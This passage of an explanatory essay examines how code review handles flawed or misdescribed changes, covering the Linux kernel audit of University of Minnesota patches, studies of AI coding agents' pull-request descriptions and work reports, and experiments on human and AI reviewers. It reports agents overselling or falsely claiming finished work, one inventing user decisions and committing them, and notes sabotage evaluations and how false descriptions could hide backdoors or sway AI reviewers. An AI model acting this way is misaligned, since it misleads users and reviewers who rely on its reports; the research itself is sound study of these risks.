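On 6 April 2021 Aditya Pakki, a member of the same research group, posted another faulty patch. LWN reported that maintainers questioned and rejected it within two days. On 20 April Greg KH told Pakki to stop sending "known-invalid patches", then called on developers to reject everything from the university until they knew what was going on. The researchers said the new patches were honest work from a separate project. The kernel developer Pavel Machek later agreed that the university had deceived nobody in 2021. Replying to the audit report, Machek (2021) pointed out that Greg KH had still been writing of "bad faith" on 29 April, and asked whether the developers owed the university an apology too. Attackers can pass off planted flaws as mistakes,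 but maintainers who have been deceived once may also take honest mistakes for attacks.

Giacomo Tesio disagreed with the maintainers. In a reply to the open letter, he thanked the researchers for exposing a weakness and hoped for more unannounced tests. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer who wanted help with reviewing rather than more unannounced tests, answered that people review patches in the evening in their spare time and that everyone already knew there were too few reviewers.

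The kernel project's guidelines now permit passive research on public data but allow active research on developers' behaviour only if those developers opt in. The conference created a standing ethics committee that can reject a paper regardless of its technical merit. In autumn 2021, a contributor to Bitcoin's development mailing list outlined a similar plan. Somsen (2021) replied for the moderators, citing the Linux case and asking the contributor to first make sure that the developers welcomed the idea.

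### The audit of the university's patches

The dispute also led the Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the kernel, to organise a second review of 435 accepted changes linked to the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University* reports that more than 80 developers helped with the review and repairs. They found 349 of the changes correct and 39 in need of a new fix. Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* reports that later work had already repaired another 25 and that 12 concerned code no longer in the kernel. Nine dated from long before the research group existed, and the developers removed one correct change at its author's request. The reviewers found no malicious changes.

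The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) accepted these results and also reported four patches that a visiting student had sent from a private address. According to Greg KH, maintainers had rejected all four as invalid.

The audit offers better evidence about the limits of review than the experiment does. Maintainers had missed errors in 64 of the 435 changes, or about 15%. (Greg KH rounds this up to 20% in his slides.) Almost all of the university's changes were to error-handling code in obscure hardware drivers, and few people test such code. A deliberate flaw of the same kind would have looked much like these accidental ones. The 15% is not the rate at which reviewers miss bad patches, because we would also need to know how many faulty patches from the same group the maintainers had rejected.

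The audit also showed how much work it takes to re-examine an author's contributions after trust is lost. Developers did not finish reverting and repairing the faulty changes in the main kernel until 20 May, a month after Greg KH's first complaint. In November 2021 the university asked to resume sending patches, and he and a colleague refused. Patches began to arrive in December anyway, and by January developers had noticed they were incorrect.

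The programme committee thought the researchers could have learned as much or more, with far less risk, from a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project. Participants can agree to review code without learning which changes are flawed, and the researchers can plant enough flaws to calculate a detection rate. Laboratory studies of human reviewers broadly follow this approach.

In January 2026, the Underhanded C Contest's website still presented the 2015 edition as the current one. The 2015 contests and the Minnesota study all predate today's coding agents, and people wrote the flaws used in them. AI models have since written deliberately flawed code in sabotage evaluations, which test whether a model would or could secretly damage the work it is given.

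## How often AI agents' descriptions fail to match their code

Agents' descriptions also fail to match their code in ordinary work, where nobody has planted a flaw. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) used a formula to look for such mismatches in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents, and flagged 1.7% of them. Newer studies of agents' reports to their users found false or unsupported claims far more often, in more than a third of one sample. The two rates measure different things, and neither shows how often a mismatch could conceal malicious code.

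### A score made of three rough checks

Reading 23,247 diffs closely would have taken too long, so Gong and colleagues gave each description a similarity score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, changed. The task-type part checks whether the wording fits the request's label, such as "bug fix". File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. The researchers flagged every request that scored below 0.61.

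Suppose an agent fixes a bug and claims to have added new tests, but the diff changes no test files. The description has a suitable length and reads like a bug fix, so scope and task type each score 1, while file type scores 0. The total is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, just under the threshold, so the formula flags the request.

The formula would miss a harmful line that the description leaves out, which is the case that matters more for security. In the leap-year example, the description doesn't mention the line that switches off a check on incoming data. It can still score a perfect 1 because it has the right length, names the right kinds of file and reads like a bug fix. Even a description far too short for its diff would pass with a score of 0.7 if the other two parts of the score were perfect.

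To test the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.892, where 1 is perfect agreement. Against their labels, the score had a precision of 0.742, so about three in four flagged requests were clearly misaligned. Its recall was 0.548, so it missed almost half of the clear mismatches. Both rates are based on few cases, since the published figures imply that the sample contained only about 42 clear mismatches, of which the score found about 23. The researchers also used the labelled requests to choose the threshold, which tends to inflate such rates, although the best threshold hardly changed when they repeated the choice on different parts of the sample.

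The researchers also tried a more sophisticated method, an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning. It did worse. It flagged 60% of all the requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct.

### Claims of missing work and silence about real work

The formula flagged 406 requests. The true number of mismatches is probably higher, because about 3% of the unflagged requests in the labelled sample were clear mismatches. Rates differed about twentyfold between agents.

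| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Share flagged | Merged, if flagged | Merged, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All five | 23,247 | 406 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

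Codex wrote 72% of the requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects that one product. The rate also varied with the kind of work. The formula flagged 4.0% of chores (routine upkeep) and 3.5% of refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, but only 1.0% of requests that added tests or documentation.

The researchers then sorted 432 partial or clear mismatches into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the diff did not contain ("phantom changes"). Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text. Most of the 432 came from requests that the formula had flagged, and the formula penalises a claim about missing files more heavily than an omission. The ranking of the types therefore partly reflects how the researchers found their cases.

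Understated scope matters most for hidden code, because a description that omits the malicious lines draws the reviewer's attention away from them. Jia Tan's messages about test files worked this way. A phantom change usually leaves the software as it was, so it wastes a reviewer's time but adds nothing dangerous. The exception is false assurance, an untrue statement that code is safe or that a needed check is present. A reviewer who reads that new code validates its input may not look for the validation.

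Phantom changes were the most common type of mismatch overall, largely because they made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches. Understated scope was the most common type for Cursor (52.8%), Codex (41.9%) and Devin (41.0%).

### Whether maintainers turn mismatched requests away

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues call this a 51.7% lower acceptance rate, but the difference is 51.7 percentage points, or about 65% in relative terms. The gap suggests that maintainers notice bad descriptions and reject the code.

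Most of the gap in merge rates comes from Copilot, which accounted for 234 of the 406 flagged requests. Maintainers merged only 8 of those 234. They merged about 107 of the 172 flagged requests from the other four agents, or 62%, compared with about 82% of those agents' unflagged requests. Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 points to about 20.

Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or a sentence announcing that the agent is starting work. This suggests that many of Copilot's flagged requests were jobs that the agent announced and never finished. That may be why they failed, since a maintainer can close an empty request without noticing any subtle mismatch.

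Maintainers merged most of the other agents' flagged requests, even though the descriptions were bad enough for a crude formula to pick out. Some of these requests were false alarms, and others presumably had a terse description of good code. But the data give little reason to think that a mismatch by itself stops a change. Flagged requests even drew slightly fewer reviews on average (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64), though abandoned Copilot requests could explain that too.

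The remaining 20 points are hard to interpret. Codex accounts for most of them, and the differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code are small enough to be due to chance. Flagged requests still did worse in a regression by Gong and colleagues that controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change. But an agent that botches a task may well produce both bad code and a bad description, and a maintainer who rejects the code may not have noticed the description.

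Flagged requests that maintainers merged were open for 55.8 hours on average, against 16.0 for the rest. The paper counts the difference as roughly 40 wasted hours per request, though nobody was necessarily working on the request during that time. The average also depends on a few extreme cases. The paper's breakdown by agent leaves out three of the 115 merged flagged requests, and the mean for the remaining 112 is only about 34 hours.

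### How agents compare with people

Gong and colleagues did not score any human pull requests, so their 1.7% has no baseline. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) provides a partial one by comparing agents' pull requests from the same collection with 6,618 pull requests by people. Agents' commit messages matched their diffs somewhat better than people's did (median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68), but their pull request descriptions matched their commit messages slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). Maintainers merged 76.80% of the agents' closed pull requests and 82.82% of the people's.

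By these measures, agents describe their work about as well as people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their diffs. But similarity scores mostly measure whether two texts are about the same subject, and one malicious line among several hundred would barely change them. Pham and Ghaleb's second comparison has another weakness. The same agent usually wrote both the description and the commit messages, so the two would still agree if it left a change out of both.

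The rate is much higher under a stricter definition. Earlier research that Pham and Ghaleb cite found hallucinated content in about 20% of commit messages written by language models.

The agents' pull requests in both datasets date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they come from products that their makers have since replaced several times. A similarity score also cannot distinguish an error from a lie, because it is computed only from the description and the diff.

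### False reports of finished work

Newer studies use logs of whole working sessions, which show what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions whose developers had agreed to share them. One researcher compared every claim in each report with the agent's earlier actions, and a second checked the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57 of those.

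This rate is more than twenty times the rate for pull requests, mainly because the test is much stricter. A typical report contained about six claims that the researchers could check, and one bad claim was enough for the whole report to count. The researchers also counted claims that went beyond the evidence but weren't provably false.

Many of the bad claims accompanied real work. One agent ran a code checker, kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked, and reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work achieved. Sorting out such a case took the user 4.3 more messages on average.

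In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce (2026) used an AI judge to look for "overselling", which it defines as leaving a reasonable user with too favourable a picture of the work. The definition covers pull request descriptions and commit messages as well as chat. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and rated 1.8% as severe. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each, then committed a file that recorded these decisions as the user's.

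Transluce's 34.7% and Yang and colleagues' 37% both come from SWE-chat, where Claude models produced nearly all the responses, so neither independently confirms the other. In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the judge found overselling in 5.7%. Different users, tasks or models could explain this sixfold difference, which makes any general rate doubtful.

Transluce also found omissions harder to catch than false statements, because the judge had to check the entire session to establish that something was missing. Gong and colleagues' formula works differently but has similar trouble with omissions. Both methods are therefore weakest on understated scope, the kind of mismatch that would best conceal a backdoor.

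*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 sessions, which contained 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report of the agent's own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became less frequent overall, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate reports. This doesn't mean inaccurate reports became more common, since a larger share of a smaller total can be a smaller number.

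The method also leaves out every false report that the developer believed. This gap is modest for a study of everyday friction, but it would include every successful cover story for malicious code. Developers also could not rely on agents to correct themselves, since agents put things right unprompted in only about 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution.

When agents' reports are false, they usually overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared final reports with the record of the work. All nine reports that the record contradicted claimed that the job was complete. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion was wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewers should focus on checking claims of success.

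AI judges can struggle to do that checking. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied benchmarks in which a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Agents claimed success in 45–48% of their failed runs on some sets of tasks, but in only 3% on another. On the main benchmark, no AI judge scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple detectors based on word frequencies reached 0.83. The judges responded to confident closing language.

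Models find more of the unfaithful claims in an agent's report when they are given better instructions. Yang and colleagues built a detector on the model GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into claims and compares each one with the session log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given the same log but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%. Both versions need the log, which a maintainer usually does not have when a stranger submits a pull request.

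Even with session logs, Tang and colleagues could not determine why 48% of the inaccurate reports were false. Most of the cases look like haste or overconfidence. To study deliberate deception, researchers rely on sabotage evaluations, where they control what the model is trying to do.

### What reviewers think of agents' code

A mismatch does more damage if reviewers are inclined to trust agents. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they are. The researchers compared new functions with code already in the project and scored each pull request by its closest match. Agents averaged 0.2867 and people 0.1532, so agents were more inclined to rewrite code that already existed. Yet reviewers' comments on agents' requests were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than their comments on people's requests. Huang and colleagues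 suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant.

GitHub's review guide goes further and says that reviewers "feel better about approving" agents' code, which the study did not measure. The study used a language model trained on general English to classify the emotional tone of the comments, and it also found more sadness in comments on agents' requests. The redundancy scores came from a single project, while the comments came from many, so the study cannot show that reviewers were pleased with the redundant code in particular. People may also see little point in being angry with a bot.

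Reviewers say they are more suspicious of pull requests from agents than from people. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 64.9% had less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they could not resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% would block an AI-authored request, compared with 19.4% for a human one. They also relied less on test coverage and more on working through critical cases themselves.

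These answers describe what reviewers believe they do, and a tired reviewer with a long queue may act differently. Reviewers' caution also makes no difference to the many agent-written pull requests that no person reviews.

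## Experiments on human reviewers

Reviewers often miss security flaws in code changes, even well-known ones in plain view. In two online experiments, between 3% and 68% of reviewers found a planted flaw on a single reading, depending on the flaw and on whether they had been asked to think about security. Labels that marked a patch as urgent or its author as senior had much less effect on detection. No published experiment seems to have tested how a deliberately false change description affects reviewers.

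### A textbook flaw in plain view

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Of these reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted a security flaw in the change but did not say that the study was about security.

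For 80 participants, the flaw was SQL injection, a standard textbook example in which a program inserts a user's input directly into a database command, so an attacker can add their own commands. For the other 66, the code never checked whether a number was negative, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from trusting unchecked input, but only SQL injection has a pattern that developers learn to recognise on sight.

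In the first review, 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection and 14 of the 66 (21%) found the missing number check. The researchers then warned everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the missing check. Even after the warning, 19% of the SQL injection group and 68% of the other group never found the flaw.

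Most of those who succeeded on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices", one wrote. The change also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found in the first review and nobody found in the second, so a second look alone probably did little. Still, nobody took a second look without the warning, so some of the improvement could have come from looking twice.

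The 21% figure is probably a better guide to hidden code than the 65% figure, because a careful attacker would avoid a pattern that textbooks warn about. However, even the missing number check was not disguised.

### Asking for a security review

The 2021 results suggested that many reviewers knew enough to find the flaw but weren't looking for it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this idea by randomly assigning 150 participants to four groups with different instructions. Each participant then reviewed the same 160-line Java change for registering users of a web service.

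The change had two planted flaws. If a database error occurred, the program could write a user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break quickly.

One group received no special instructions. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security issues and explained what a software vulnerability is. Two of these groups also received a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a short one with 7 items chosen to fit this change. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

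| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last percentage as 61%, which doesn't match its own count of 28 out of 41.)

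Braz and colleagues say that reviewers asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. Of the 117 reviewers with security instructions, 84 found at least one flaw and 33 found none, which gives odds of about 2.5. Of the 33 without these instructions, 8 found a flaw and 25 did not, which gives odds of 0.32, about an eighth as high. In percentages, 72% of the instructed reviewers found at least one flaw, compared with 24% of the others, so a short instruction tripled the success rate.

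The checklists added no measurable benefit, although their items described the flaws almost explicitly. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to use it. One participant who missed the MD5 flaw had considered the method during the review and judged it a good choice. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

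Developers rarely look for security problems without being instructed to. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 developers what they focus on when they review code, and only 9 mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it. In separate interviews, seven of ten developers assumed that another team or another part of the system took care of security. An uninstructed participant in the password experiment reasoned the same way: "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

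These results matter for change descriptions because a description also affects what reviewers look for. If a short request can triple the share of reviewers who find a flaw, a description that presents a change as being about style or speed might lower it, though neither experiment tested this. The rate also had little room to fall, since only one uninstructed reviewer in 33 noticed the password in the log. A false assurance that the code is safe could do more harm when the reviewer would otherwise have checked the right place.

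Every participant in both experiments reviewed a flawed change, so the results don't show how many false alarms a security instruction would cause. A maintainer who receives mostly harmless changes would need to know this before asking for a security review of every one.

### Urgent patches and senior authors

In past attacks, newcomers pressed Lasse Collin to hand over xz, and the PHP attacker used the founder's name. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, tested milder versions of pressure and borrowed reputation on 37 students, 28 of them at master's or doctoral level.

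Each student reviewed six patches for old bugs in an open-source charting library while a camera tracked their eye movements. The researchers labelled each patch as high or low priority and described its author as either a "Senior Developer" paid $100 an hour or a "Developer" paid $40. They varied the labels but kept the code the same. The students had ten minutes per patch and did not know the purpose of the study.

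| Measure | High priority | Low priority | Senior author | Junior author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches accepted | 56% | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| Correct answers | 70% | 63% | 68% | 65% |
| Average time per patch | 449 seconds | 406 seconds | 429 seconds | 420 seconds |

Students spent about 11% longer on patches marked high priority and rated their overall quality higher. But the label had no statistically significant effect on whether they accepted a patch (p = 0.5).

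The author's seniority had even less effect. The students paid slightly more attention to the relevant parts of the code when the author was supposedly senior, but there was no measurable change in how long they took, how accurate they were or what they accepted.

These results are evidence against the idea that reviewers will approve a change simply because an attacker adds an urgent label or an impressive job title. The urgent label made the students take more time. Yabesi and colleagues report a "substantial influence" on the participants' decisions, but their acceptance figures do not support this.

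The experiment was too small to rule out an effect, however. It produced 222 reviews, or roughly 110 for each label. With so few reviews, the true difference in acceptance rates between high-priority and low-priority patches could be almost 20 percentage points. The researchers also made many comparisons, so one or two of their positive results could be due to chance. Their methods section opens by describing a different study, about GitHub Copilot, so the paper needs careful reading.

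The labels also put much less pressure on reviewers than real attacks do. A high-priority label does not create a deadline, and every student had the same ten minutes. Collin, by contrast, accepted a doubtful translation change because he did not want to delay a release. A job title beside an unfamiliar name is also less persuasive than Jia Tan's two years of competent work.

A larger experiment also found little effect from a label, in this case one identifying the code's author as a person or an AI system. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) concerns small revisions that a reviewer can accept with a single click. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions of the 385 developers who took part, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was harder to understand.

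This contrasts with the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which most practitioners said they trusted AI-authored pull requests less. People may overstate their caution, or apply it to whole pull requests but not to small revisions. Two earlier laboratory studies that Rahman and colleagues cite did find effects. In one, students accepted slightly fewer changes when they believed a machine had written them. In the other, 28 participants inspected and repaired code differently when they knew that a language model had produced it, and some checked more thoroughly.

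On this evidence, complex code is a greater danger than a favorable label. A reviewer who can't follow a change has to rely on something else, and the description is the most readily available source. None of these experiments measured whether reviewers rely more on the description when the code is hard to follow.

### Following a machine's lead

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It matters here because a reviewer may now read AI-written descriptions, summaries and review comments before looking at any code.

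*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code and, for some tasks, were given a review written by ChatGPT. They could delete, reword or add to its comments. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the parts of the code it pointed to, but they did not find a greater number of serious problems than reviewers who worked without it.

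The experiment therefore shows that machine-written text can direct a reviewer's attention. It does not show that the developers missed more flaws as a result, and nobody had altered ChatGPT's reviews to mislead the developers. An altered review that pointed only to harmless lines might have a worse effect, but this is a guess.

In a survey for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one practitioner feared that colleagues would ignore problems the review tool had not flagged, assuming "the bot would have written it". This was only one person's opinion, and developers in the same study closed 26.2% of the tool's comments without acting on them, so they did not follow it blindly.

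*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing how people handle AI-written code with a planted flaw. The researchers gave 30 professional developers, including 12 security experts, three programming tasks that involved encryption, a database query and an internet address lookup. One group used a chat assistant that wrote code on request, another used a tool that completed code as they typed, and a third had no AI tool. The researchers had poisoned both tools to suggest insecure code.

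Developers with the chat-style assistant accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Of their finished programs, 70% to 100% were vulnerable, compared with 30% to 80% for the group with the completion tool. In a separate survey of 238 people, most of them students, respondents had trusted completion tools more than chat-style assistants.

These rates are alarming, but they come from small groups of people who were writing code, not reviewing it. Reviewers may do better, because they are supposed to look for reasons to reject a change, while a developer who has asked for code wants to use it and finish the task. On the other hand, the developers in this experiment were working on short programs of their own that they were free to test, and reviewing several hundred unfamiliar lines is harder.

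Writing code and reviewing it are also less distinct now than in 2023. A developer who merges an agent's work after reading only its final summary may be in much the same position as the participants who accepted poisoned suggestions.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that automation bias may lead people to accept an agent's detailed, authoritative-looking description without checking it, and that an error in the description can then mislead later stages of the review, including the choice of reviewers. The argument is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment to support it.

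### The missing experiment

Researchers have varied the instructions, the priority, the named author and the complexity of the code. No published experiment appears to have given one group of reviewers a flawed diff with a true description and another group the same diff with a deliberately false one. The hypocrite commits study sent misleading patches to real maintainers, but far too few to measure any effect.

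The closest experiment on text that accompanies code is *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022). It randomly varied a hint about how difficult a piece of code would be to understand, then asked 256 people, mostly students, to rate the code. The hint significantly shifted their ratings towards the difficulty it suggested, which is known as an anchoring effect. A short hint can therefore change how people judge code, but these participants were not looking for flaws, and a rating is easier to influence than whether someone finds a bug.

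In a study by Yabesi and colleagues, students looked mainly at the summary of each patch and at the changed code, which suggests that reviewers do read descriptions. The researchers also asked the students how far each patch did what its summary claimed. But they never varied the summary, so the answers can't show whether anyone would have noticed a false one.

Records of real pull requests can't settle the matter either. Pirouzkhah and colleagues note that nobody had empirically investigated how descriptions affect the effectiveness of review. In their data, pull requests that explained the code had 12% to 21% higher odds of being merged. This is a small difference in practice. If maintainers would otherwise merge 80 of every 100 requests, 20% higher odds would raise that to about 83. It is also only a correlation, so the explanations may not have caused the additional merges.

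Researchers could run the missing experiment by reusing the password change from 2022 and giving each group a different description, such as one that leaves out the logging code, one that describes it accurately and one that falsely says the log contains no personal data. To measure false alarms, some participants would review a clean version of the code. The groups would need to be larger than in past studies. For example, an 80% chance of noticing a drop in detection from 46% to 30% would require about 140 reviewers per description.

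Until someone runs such a test, the claim that false descriptions help flaws get past human reviewers rests on indirect evidence. Instructions strongly affect what people find, and prior hints affect how they judge code. Both findings make the claim likely, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

### From a few patches to a queue

Most of these experiments tested people under conditions that differ from today's reviews. Participants in the two vulnerability experiments each reviewed one change of about 150 lines, with no others waiting. They were volunteers, and the researchers excluded people who had not made a serious attempt. A maintainer at the end of a long day might do worse. One developer interviewed by Braz and Bacchelli said that attention drops when there is a lot of code to review, and that interruptions make it harder to keep the whole system in mind.

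Unlike the participants, maintainers also know their own project, can run the code and can ask the author questions. The detection rates from the experiments therefore can't be applied directly to real projects, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low. The findings about people, such as how much a security instruction helps, are more likely to hold in real projects than the exact percentages.

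The volume of agents' work is a separate problem. The students in the eye-tracking experiment spent about seven minutes on each short patch. At that pace, a reviewer working eight hours without a break would finish fewer than 70 patches, while agents can produce changes around the clock.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them. A maintainer may have read some of these without leaving a comment. If only the other 39% had a reviewer, and each reviewer had the same 21% chance of finding a flaw that uninstructed people had with MD5, reviewers would catch about 8% of such flaws. This calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that better instructions can't help much when changes go unreviewed.

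Even a recorded review may not have come from a person. Agents wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments in the same collection, so a false description often has to mislead another model first, and that model may have similar biases.

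## Experiments on AI reviewers

AI reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same code when the text around it changes. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found this in all eight models they tested. A false claim that a safety check exists is especially harmful because models often accept it without checking the code, whereas they tend to verify a false warning. The size of the effect is disputed, and one large study found that misleading code comments made no measurable difference.

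### What an AI reviewer reads

An AI reviewer is a language model whose prompt contains the diff and an instruction to look for problems. Most tools add other text to the prompt. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the review tool PR-Agent adds the pull request's title, description and branch name. CodeRabbit, a similar tool, adds the title, description and commit messages, along with the verdicts of other scanners. Whoever wrote the change also wrote most of this text. In the leap-year example, the prompt would contain the agent's account of the bug together with the two changed lines.

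Without a description of what a change is for, a reviewer can't tell whether the code does it. Context from the rest of the project helps too, because the diff alone may not show which programs the change affects. OpenAI gives the example of renaming a field in a service's response, which looks like routine cleanup but breaks any program that still expects the old name.

Adding context indiscriminately can also distract a model from problems it would otherwise catch, according to *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), which tested reviewers on Go code. The added context was material about the project, not an author's claims about the change. The paper recommends keeping an extra pass without context, which uses little compute and recovers some of the lost findings.

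### Same code, different context

Shahriar and colleagues kept the code the same and changed a sentence or two in the prompt. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, the repaired version of each, and another 2,212 vulnerable code samples in Java and Python. They tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They varied three kinds of context: the author's reputation, the framing of the task and the result of an earlier scan. Each had a reassuring and an alarming version. The author might be a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, for instance, and the earlier scan might have marked the code safe or vulnerable. A model is susceptible to a kind of context if the two versions change how often it calls the code vulnerable:

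difference = P("vulnerable" | alarming context) − P("vulnerable" | reassuring context)

For vulnerable functions, this difference is a gap in recall, the share of real flaws that the model finds. Models differ in recall even under a neutral prompt, so the researchers divided each gap by the model's recall under that prompt. Suppose a model finds 60 of 100 flaws with a neutral prompt, 70 with alarming context and 50 with reassuring context. The gap is 20 percentage points, and the relative gap is 20/60, or 33%.

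Measured this way, the average across the eight models was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for the author's reputation. Framing had the largest effect, but the team that runs the reviewer normally writes the task and can choose its wording. Among human reviewers, a short security instruction tripled the share who found a flaw. Claims about earlier scans or the author's standing are harder to control because they often come from the code's author. When the prompt included a claim that an automated analysis had marked the code safe, the share of flaws that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found in the C and C++ functions was about 12 points lower than with a neutral prompt.

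The models did not all respond in the same direction. GPT 5.2's detection rate was about 9 points lower when it was told that an earlier scan had marked the code vulnerable than when it was told the scan had marked it safe. Claude missed nearly the same number of flaws whether the author was described as a senior security engineer or a junior developer, but they were not all the same flaws. It missed 12 only when the author was described as senior and 15 only when the author was described as junior. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but an average difference near zero doesn't prove that a model ignores the context.

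Context mattered more for flaws that are hard to see. The author's reputation shifted recall by an average of 17 points for flaws that a reviewer can find only by following the program's state or reasoning about its arithmetic. It shifted recall by about 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, which a careful attacker would avoid.

### More flags, but no better judgement

An alarming prompt led most models to find more flaws but also to flag more of the repaired functions, which shows that they had not examined the code more carefully. Across 48 combinations of model and context, each extra point of recall came with about one extra point in the false positive rate, the share of harmless functions that a model wrongly flags.

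Precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, therefore stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. The following invented figures show how this can happen in a set of 100 vulnerable and 100 repaired functions.

| Context | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 40 | 35 | 53% |
| Neutral | 60 | 55 | 52% |
| Alarming | 80 | 75 | 52% |
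| Alarming, if the model also judged better | 80 | 55 | 59% |

In the first three rows, the model finds twice as many flaws with alarming context as with reassuring context, but its flags are no more likely to be right, so the context changes only how readily it flags code. If the model had become more skilled, it would find more real flaws without raising more false alarms, as in the last row.

Half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, so flagging them at random would give a precision of about 0.5. The models did barely better. The test was hard, since each repaired function differed from its vulnerable version by only a small fix, but the low precision means that the models had little skill that the context could improve or damage.

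The explanations also suggest that a model can correctly flag vulnerable code for the wrong reason. GPT 5.2 passed nine vulnerable functions under the neutral prompt and when the author was described as junior, but flagged them when the author was described as a senior security engineer. Its explanations named the real flaw in two cases, were partly right in two and were wrong in five. The prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have made some look worse than they were.

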